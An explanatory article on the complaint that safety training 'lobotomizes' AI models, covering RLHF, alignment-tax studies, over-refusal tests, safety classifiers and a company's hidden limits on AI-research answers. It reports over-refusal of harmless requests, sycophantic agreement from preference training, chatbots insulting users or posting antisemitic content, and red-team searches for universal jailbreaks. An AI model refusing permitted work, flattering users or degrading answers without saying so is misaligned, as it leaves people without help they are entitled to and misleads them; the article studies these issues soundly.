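# The objection that safety training "lobotomizes" AI models

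## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

The "lobotomy" objection is a group of complaints that the training and filters meant to keep AI language models such as ChatGPT or Claude from doing harm also make them less able and build in censorship. The people who raise it include supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours faster technological development and opposes most restrictions on AI, as well as critics of "woke AI" and many users who noticed a chatbot getting worse. They don't all mean the same thing by "lobotomized", which can mean that a model has lost a skill, that it still has the skill but declines to use it, or that it repeats its maker's politics. Where a safety measure acts in the system determines which of these it could cause.

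### How developers make an assistant

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Its developers take an enormous body of writing, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it gives a high probability to each token that in fact comes next. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

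$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights to increase this product across the whole body of text, and the result is a base model. It has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it has been trained only to continue documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

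Everything after that is post-training. It starts with imitation: people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers by much the same method as before. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs as follows:

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits those choices. In the usual formulation the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
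3. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, the algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood after imitation, KL measures how far their probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without the penalty, the model can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward model. The penalty also helps to preserve what the model could already do, but it measures drift only on the requests that come up in training, so it does not guarantee that the model will keep abilities those requests never use.

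Safety training, the part of post-training meant to stop harmful outputs or bad conduct, happens mostly through the examples and comparisons. Developers commonly ask raters to look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers had used one such collection of comparisons, which Anthropic published in 2022, to train more than 200 models. Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. One answer explains how, the other declines, and the rater picks the one that declines. That choice goes through the same kind of reward model and affects the same weights as a choice between a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a muddled one. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it listed the ability to "reject inappropriate requests" alongside other trained abilities, such as answering follow-up questions and admitting mistakes.

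Much reinforcement learning now uses no human preferences. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the right one, and in coding it can run the model's code against tests, so the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. This training improves reasoning. Critics are therefore wrong to blame post-training as a whole for making models stupid, since it also gives them much of their skill at hard problems.

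Two other kinds of control do not change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer puts in front of every conversation and can change in minutes. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok, in its published system prompt, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's training probably contributed too.

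The other is a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them or send them to another model. An early version appeared in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. After players complained that its filters blocked innocent stories, the developer changed the arrangement in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that a request that tripped OpenAI's filter would then go to the developer's own models, and the player could carry on. OpenAI's model was as capable as before, but some players' requests never reached it.

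### How "lobotomy" came to be the word

Microsoft's Bing chatbot was one of the first that people called "lobotomized", though most of what Microsoft did to it was not training. Microsoft unveiled the chatbot on February 7, 2023, and within days it was insulting users, declaring its love for some of them and insisting that its real name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft responded mostly by limiting the length of conversations. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, the limits were 50 messages a day and five exchanges per conversation, and Bing would no longer talk about itself. Windows Latest (2023) tested the restricted chatbot on February 21, found it "very dumbed down", and noticed that it no longer made questionnaires. Gizmodo used the metaphor in the headline of its look back at that February, *Mourn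 the Death of Sydney, Microsoft's Lobotomized AI*.

Microsoft did not say exactly what it had changed, so it may have done some retraining. But a cap of five exchanges does not change a model's weights, and it would be enough to end the long, strange conversations that people missed.

Users soon applied the word more broadly. In a 2023 Hacker News thread, *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a programmer complained that GPT-4 had once solved complex coding problems and now botched a two-line change to a ten-line block of code. "They lobotomized it", he wrote, attributing the decline to the difficulty of serving the model to so many people, not to safety measures. Later, in Futurism's *Users Are Saying ChatGPT Has Been Lobotomized by a Secret New Update*, the suspected cause was a change meant to protect teenagers. In either case, a user who sees a worse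 answer cannot tell whether the company changed the weights, added a filter, switched to a cheaper model or did nothing.

### The critics' case

Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware. He co-founded e/acc through his pseudonymous X account, "Based Beff Jezos", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen once called a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He explains his thinking at length in a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He argues from thermodynamics that arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy are more likely to persist and grow. In his view, a civilisation therefore has to keep adapting to last, and it does so by keeping many different ideas, companies and technologies in competition.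 He calls this maintaining variance, and argues that restrictions on speech, on AI research and on what models may say all reduce it.

Verdon bases part of the argument on his own experience. Posting under a pseudonym showed him how much he had been holding back, and he concluded that "restricting your speech back propagates to restricting your thoughts". The phrase is nearly literal for a language model. Backpropagation carries an error in a network's output back to its weights, so penalising what the model writes changes the weights that produce its writing. Verdon drew the parallel himself, saying that "freedom of speech for LLMs will induce freedom of thought for the LLMs". Finding out whether the change makes a model worse at thinking would require measurements, and he offered none.

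He is not against safe products. In the same interview he said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers would then choose reliable systems that do what they want. He opposed an alliance between large AI companies and government, and asked for a "separation of AI and state".

By June 2026, when Verdon spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, his case had come to centre on control. He said that people who fear AI catastrophe want to reduce variance so that they can feel in control, but "by killing variance, you're killing exploration". Hsu suggested keeping as much variance as possible and cutting only the small chance that it goes terribly wrong. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because disruptive inventions come from the same rare extremes. That is a fair reason to expect that reducing variance would lose some inventions,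 but it doesn't show that the loss would outweigh the disasters avoided, which is what the two sides disagree about. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and everyone else. In a separate exchange that month, it was Andriy Burkov, a writer on machine learning, who used the word "lobotomized", and Verdon's reply to him was about concentrated power.

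Andreessen's case is about speech. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues against several fears about AI, including the fear that its output will damage society. In response to the idea of "AI alignment" with human values, he asks, "Whose human values?" He grants that no platform can allow everything, since every country bans some material. But he expects that once a system for restricting the worst content exists, governments and activists will demand that it cover more and more, as he says he watched happen with social media. He thinks the stakes would be higher with AI because it is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". He blames "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" and ends the passage by telling readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

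The argument in that passage doesn't depend on models losing ability, but it does treat two groups as one. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objects that most people who fear an AI catastrophe are not the ones who want speech codes. Andreessen partly concedes this when he says that the people worried about AI killing everyone dislike what has happened to their vocabulary. The confusion arose because outsiders saw one technique in use and reasonably assumed it served a single purpose. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI had put remarkable effort into preventing embarrassing, racist output, and that its main tool was RLHF, which safety researchers were using in their own experiments.

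Musk gave the shortest version in a December 2022 post, which The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quotes: "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." He repeated the charge when he announced a rival, "TruthGPT", saying that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie", The Post Millennial reported. The full argument would be that if raters reward the acceptable answer over the true one, the model learns to assert things that its own evidence does not support, that this habit may spread to subjects unrelated to politics, and that a powerful system that deceives people is dangerous. This is an argument about AI safety, and researchers who worry about deceptive AI would accept most of its steps.

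The objection equates "woke" with false, which is doubtful. Fortune (2023) described a well-known complaint from early 2023 that ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump but readily wrote one praising Joe Biden. That is inconsistent treatment, but a refusal to write a poem is not a claim that could be false. ChatGPT's explanation that it could only "provide neutral and informative answers" comes closer to a falsehood. It is also unclear how much of any political lean comes from training to please raters. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Good Morning America that some critics trace it to the text the model learned from. If they are right, a base model without safety training would have a political lean too.

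### Three claims in one complaint

These complaints come to three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false. Clumsy safety training could make a model worse at arithmetic without making it politically biased. A filter could block questions about viruses without reducing the model's knowledge. A model could be slanted on every contested issue and still be excellent at mathematics.

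The best support for the claim that training destroys ability comes from how RLHF works. Knowledge and behaviour are stored in the same weights, the reward model only approximates human judgement, and the procedure doesn't directly reward keeping skills that the training requests don't use. Observers close to the work have reported losses, most famously a Microsoft researcher who said that GPT-4's drawings of a unicorn got worse as OpenAI trained it for safety. If such losses are large and unavoidable, safety carries an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance on other tasks, and a developer who skips safety training gains an advantage. That would be bad news for anyone worried about AI risk, and it would make alignment methods that sacrifice less performance more valuable. It would also be awkward for Verdon, who expects the market to favour safe systems, because buyers will choose them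 much more readily if safety makes a product more useful than if it makes the product less capable.

It is easier to show that safeguards withhold abilities the model still has, since refusals and safety classifiers are meant to do that. The critics' strongest point here is that a classifier usually can't tell a virologist from a terrorist, so it blocks both, while the company's own staff may keep the full model. This is close to Verdon's fear of a capability gap, and it recurs in the 2026 dispute over the limits Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5. For work on AI risk, withheld ability has nearly the opposite implication from destroyed ability. The dangerous knowledge survives, so the protection lasts only as long as nobody tricks the filter or steals the weights. But a company can loosen an overly strict filter without retraining the model.

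The objection also claims that developers impose their views. A weak form of this claim is hard to deny, because a handful of companies write the content policies (the rules on which subjects and views a product will handle), hire the raters and tell them what to prefer, for products used by more than a billion people. This is why Andreessen asks whose values are being used. A group of researchers who call themselves AI optimists go further in a statement reproduced in the 2023 forum post *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*. They say that controlling AI has turned out to be easy, which leaves only the question of who will do it.

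But developers can impose a view on a model only if they can steer it. They would need that ability to build Musk's truth-seeking AI as much as a "woke" one, and also to build the chatbots that the US government asked for in its 2025 order against "woke AI". In July 2025, xAI wanted a bolder Grok and got one that praised Hitler. Choosing better values would not have been enough to prevent that, because the company also needed a reliable way to get the behaviour it had asked for. Research on intent alignment addresses this problem by looking for ways to build systems that try to do what their designers or operators want.

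## Whether safety training makes models less capable

To measure the alignment tax, researchers give a model the same tests of skill before and after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the model's weights before and after, and $\Phi$ is its score on a set of general tests. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain. The answer depends heavily on which tests go into $\Phi$ and which two models someone compares.

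### A worked example

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that seem to strongly support the objection. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drops 16.72 points, from 82.22 to 65.50, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. It drops only 2.08 points on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and its score rises on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

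However, nobody actually trained the model that scored 65.50. The researchers began with a model that had already learned to imitate good answers. They added one layer and trained it on comparisons meant to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. They could then blend the outputs with and without the new layer:

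$$h = \lambda\, h_{\text{after}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{before}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of raw scores from which the model picks its next token. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the model before preference training, and 1 gives the model as trained. Setting it to 2 pushes the model twice as far in the same direction, which roughly imitates training with half the penalty on drift. The fall from 82.22 to 65.50 is the change between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$.

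| Model and test | Before ($\lambda=0$) | As trained ($\lambda=1$) | Extrapolated ($\lambda=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 82.22 | 72.71 | 65.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.39 | 70.37 | 69.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 56.37 | 58.44 | 61.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 57.01 | 60.65 | 54.74 |

The training itself therefore lowered Qwen's maths score by 9.51 points, which is still a serious loss. But the same method and preference data raised the maths score of Llama3.1-8B, a similar model from Meta, by 3.64 points. The preference data also mixed harmlessness with general helpfulness, so the experiment can't show how much of Qwen's loss came from safety training.

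### What the first studies found

The best-known early figures come from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then used RLHF to tune versions of GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred the tuned model's answers about 85% of the time.

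Even so, the tuned models lost ground on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI's remedy was to mix some of the original text prediction back into the reinforcement learning, by adding this term to the quantity that training maximises:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

This term rewards the model $\pi$ for continuing to predict ordinary text $x$ well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the losses, though some remained, and raters didn't like the answers any less. OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they ranked the training answers, so these losses come mostly from teaching a model to follow instructions.

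*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), an Anthropic study, bears more directly on the critics' claim because it covers training for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After training, the small ones did worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and scored about the same as before when it contained a few. Worked examples show a base model what kind of answer is wanted, so RLHF may have made existing ability easier to use without adding much.

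OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. This is direct evidence against a large general loss of capability in what was then the strongest public model, although multiple-choice questions don't test writing or drawing.

The same report did find one clear cost. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 70% probability turn out right about 70% of the time. A common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

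$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$. On a subset of MMLU the base model's error was 0.007, and after post-training it was 0.074, about ten times larger. GPT-4 still knew the answers, but the probabilities it gave them had become a worse guide to whether it was right.

### The best evidence for the critics

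Later experiments on open models found much larger losses. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, lost much of what it had learned from text prediction. Common methods of preventing this also weakened the effect of RLHF. The best compromise was simply to average the weights from before and after RLHF.

The most striking results come from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. When every refusal in the data followed the same short piece of "thinking", the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. The underlying model had scored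 higher, at 40.76%, before it was trained to reason. On 30 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, s1.1-32B went from 12 right answers to 4.

When the refusals included long reasoning, the average fell only to 56.31, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions. A second reasoning model, LIMO32B, lost about 8 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and became no safer.

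This is strong evidence that safety data can damage a model's abilities, since the added training contained only safety data. The worst result probably occurred because training on 1,000 examples with the same short thought taught the model to stop thinking early. If so, the model may have kept some of the ability it seemed to lose, but the experiment didn't test this.

Safety training can also harm non-reasoning models. When Sun and colleagues applied DPO with 10,000 safety examples to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, its score on IFEval fell from 67.28 to 41.22. IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. A user of that model would have good reason to say that safety training had made it less capable.

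### Costs of pleasing raters

Some of what people blame on safety training comes from preference training in general. One example is loss of variety, the measurable form of Guillaume Verdon's complaint about lost variance. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with plain imitation on summarising and following instructions. RLHF models handled unfamiliar requests better but gave much less varied answers. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote argumentative essays with help from GPT-3, with help from InstructGPT, or alone. The essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Critics are therefore right that post-training can make writing more uniform, but neither study shows that safety examples cause this, and raters who keep rewarding the same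 pleasant style would be enough to produce it.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with up to 7 billion weights on Anthropic's general-purpose comparisons. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, and the models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness comparisons teach a model to flatter users by agreeing with whatever they say. Most of the harm appeared at the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning.

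This flattery is close to Elon Musk's fear that raters train a model to lie, except that here the user seems to want the lie. It isn't inevitable, since TruthfulQA scores rose in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which used different preference data. If the helpfulness examples cause the flattery, removing the safety examples would do little to reduce it.

### How far developers can reduce the tax

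One approach is to stop safety training from moving the weights in directions that hurt other skills. A gradient is the list of small changes to the weights that would alter a model's error fastest. Sun and colleagues compute gradients on a small sample of general tasks, then subtract from the safety gradient $g$ whatever part points along them:

$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

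The $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-task gradients, so a small step along $\tilde{g}$ should leave performance on those tasks almost unchanged. Ordinary safety training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 64.33 to 57.30, while this version kept it at 63.03. Llama's score fell to 41.22 with ordinary training but much less, to 63.77, with this version. However, Llama scored only 85.89 for resisting harmful requests, compared with 97.66 under ordinary DPO, and Qwen's score on a test with deliberately misleading wording fell almost as much as it had under ordinary training.

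Better feedback can help too. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, replaced the usual single reward with 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and didn't let high marks elsewhere make up for a harmful answer. They started with a Llama model already tuned to comply with harmful requests, and trained it only on such requests. On one standard set of harmful requests, the share that drew an unsafe answer fell from 91% to 34%, while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test rose by 4.09%. The training also taught the model to criticise and revise its drafts, which may explain some of the gain in mathematics. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that safety training must make a model less capable.

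Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using text that included about 1% synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well. The resulting base model chose the bad option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added text. After identical post-training, average scores on seven ability tests were 2 to 4 points lower with the added text than without it. Some drops on individual tests were larger, including one from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

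*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. Wang, Yu and colleagues found in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that such remedies still left a slight drop in capability. Ulurmak and Kurban concluded in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that the evidence doesn't support treating a loss as unavoidable. Both can be right, since a small loss may be typical but avoidable.

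### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. There are good reasons to expect safety training to reduce capability less in the leading models. Anthropic's early study found that larger models lost less capability. Huang and colleagues also used what they call a simplified pipeline, which ends with a block of pure refusals, and commercial developers don't usually finish training that way. In the openly published recipe that Tice and colleagues followed, safety examples make up about 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, and the rest keep training the model's other skills.

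In the largest direct test, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, gave safety training to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The small drop is reassuring, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and in the worked example above it hardly changed while the mathematics score fell by nearly 10 points. The same researchers ran a fuller comparison on a model with 14 billion weights and found that whether it lost capability depended on the training method. Its average over five tests was 73.35 before safety training, 64.36 after the worst of the rival methods, and 73.84 after their own.

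Nobody outside the companies can determine whether safety training makes today's best commercial models less capable, because that would require comparing versions of the same model with and without it. The GPT-4 comparison is old and doesn't separate safety training from the rest of post-training. Safety training probably lowers scores on standard tests by a few points at most if the developer is careful, but it can lower them far more if the developer is careless.

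### The unicorn and the prime numbers

Critics cite two stories from 2023 more often than any of these studies. One is Microsoft researcher Sébastien Bubeck's claim that safety training made GPT-4 worse at drawing a unicorn. He had early access to the model and asked it to draw by writing code in TikZ, a language for diagrams. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the paper he wrote with colleagues, shows three attempts from about a month of GPT-4's development, each better than the last. In a talk that spring, he said the drawings got worse after that.

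His account deserves some weight because he saw versions of GPT-4 that the public never did. Asking for a unicorn is also harmless, so a refusal can't explain the decline. But he used only one prompt and judged the results by eye, and OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks. His account is consistent with GPT-4's steady exam results if the model lost a narrow skill that exams don't test, but it can't show that safety training made GPT-4 worse in general.

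In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof of their suspicion that GPT-4 had got worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a change in a model's behaviour does not necessarily mean it has lost an ability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a change in how the model guessed looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and these were counted as errors. When Chen and colleagues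 removed the marks in a revision of their paper, the June version scored 70%, higher than the March version. Their revised prime test, which included composite numbers, still showed a fall, from 84% to 51%. They traced part of it to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked, which is also a change in behaviour but does produce wrong answers.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how to tell a loss of ability from a change in behaviour. A model solved a puzzle about executives' parked cars and was then asked to list the car colours from last to first. It listed popular car colours in general. When the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request, it listed the right colours in the right order. The model could do the task all along but had become worse at guessing what the user meant. The first answer was still useless to that user, and Narayanan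 and Kapoor grant that a change in behaviour can hurt people as much as a loss of ability.

Ordinary tests can also miss such changes, because a maths problem gives a model no reason to be cautious. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested four models with 27 to 72 billion weights on harmless prompts that sound sensitive, in six languages. It compared each model with a version of itself that had lost its safety behaviour. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one tended to give less practical detail and cover less of the topic, and the difference was generally larger outside English. This may be the closest research finding to what users mean when they call a chatbot dumbed down. But the comparison versions were made from the safety-trained models, so the details they supplied must have survived the safety training.

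## Refusals and deliberate limits on what a model will do

A chatbot may refuse to answer a question it could answer, and the result is much the same for the person asking as if it couldn't. The refusal may come from the main model, which learned in training to decline such requests, or from a safety classifier that blocks the request before the main model answers.

A model learns when to refuse by generalising from the answers that raters preferred, rather than by following a list of forbidden subjects. If most of the training examples that mentioned killing ended in a refusal, the model may also refuse to tell a gardener how to kill slugs. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal.

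A classifier gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how likely it is to be harmful and steps in when the score passes a threshold, $s(x) > \tau$. Lowering $\tau$ catches more misuse and also more innocent people. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

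$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.01$$

So even this very accurate classifier would be wrong about 99% of the requests it stopped. Those numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.

Users can easily mistake either mechanism for stupidity. A model that refuses to discuss slug pellets seems not to have understood the question. A classifier may pass the request to a weaker model, whose answer really is worse. If another company has built its app on the model, the user may see only an error or a vague reply.

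### Measuring over-refusal and softening it

The best-known early test of over-refusal is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process in the programming language Python. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model could get a perfect score on the harmless ones by never refusing anything. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the harmless prompts outright. It refused fewer when the researchers removed its standard system prompt, so some of its excessive caution came from instructions that Meta could have changed without retraining the model.

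Developers now publish tests of this kind when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal". That result covers prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, so it is a poor guide to how often a biology student will trigger one of the separate classifiers.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a training method called safe completions to replace some flat refusals. Its earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for questions with both good and bad uses. OpenAI gave the example of someone asking how much energy is needed to ignite fireworks, who could be planning a display or building a bomb. The new method grades the answer instead of the request. It penalises unsafe content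 according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, including safe partial answers. GPT-5 could therefore leave out the exact figures and tell the user where a licensed professional would find them.

Partial help is usually better than none, but it can make the limit harder to see. Users know that something is missing when a model flatly refuses, but if it gives a vague answer without explaining what it left out, they may conclude that it knows little about fireworks. Yoon and colleagues found that safety-trained models gave less practical detail even when they answered, which suggests that this drawback is real.

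### One model with two sets of limits

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had new classifiers. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable's classifiers were meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When they detected such a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Software that called Fable directly got an error with a reason, unless its developer had set Opus 4.8 to answer instead.

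The classifiers withheld ability without destroying it. Anthropic's card reports that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers didn't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the weaker model.

That average covers very different users. A web designer might never trigger a classifier, but Anthropic said it was sending "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Opus 4.8 for the time being. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to the older model, though he still thought Fable 5 was the best model available. Anthropic did not dispute that the limits were too broad, and said it had prioritized releasing the model safely and soon over avoiding false alarms.

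One of Anthropic's own tests gives an idea of what biologists were missing. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

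Anthropic treated this result as a warning, because a model that can stand in for a rare specialist in protecting crops might do the same for someone designing a weapon. But protecting crops is also valuable work, and the classifiers would probably have sent people who do it to Opus 4.8. The critics are right that such limits hinder valuable work. Whether the limits are justified depends on how well the safeguards keep out people who mean harm.

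The evidence that the safeguards work was fairly good for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside participants in a paid contest spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For biology, Anthropic concedes in the card that a highly capable government making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

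Limits of this kind are easy to adjust. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 7 update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, especially for everyday health and study questions. Adjustments can also make the limits stricter. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it earlier that summer, a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

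### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's June 9 system card also disclosed a limit that users were not supposed to notice. The passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, described measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by adjusting the request or the model's workings. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

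For the people affected, this was closer to what "lobotomy" suggests than any refusal is, because the model would try to help and do it badly. But the intervention affected only the flagged requests, and the same model could do the work well without it.

Anthropic's main reason was that it feared speeding up AI development as a whole. It worried that Claude would help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards, although it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were those likely to ignore them. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards protected an American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

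In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it kept the limits secret because people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. The company can aim a hidden one at a narrower set of requests, release it sooner and disturb fewer innocent users. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but secrecy leaves the innocent users who are still affected worse off in one respect, because they don't know to check a deliberately bad answer or ask another model.

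The objections came from people with different views of AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk is hype and lets large companies behave like monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said that people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's would find the model "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it".

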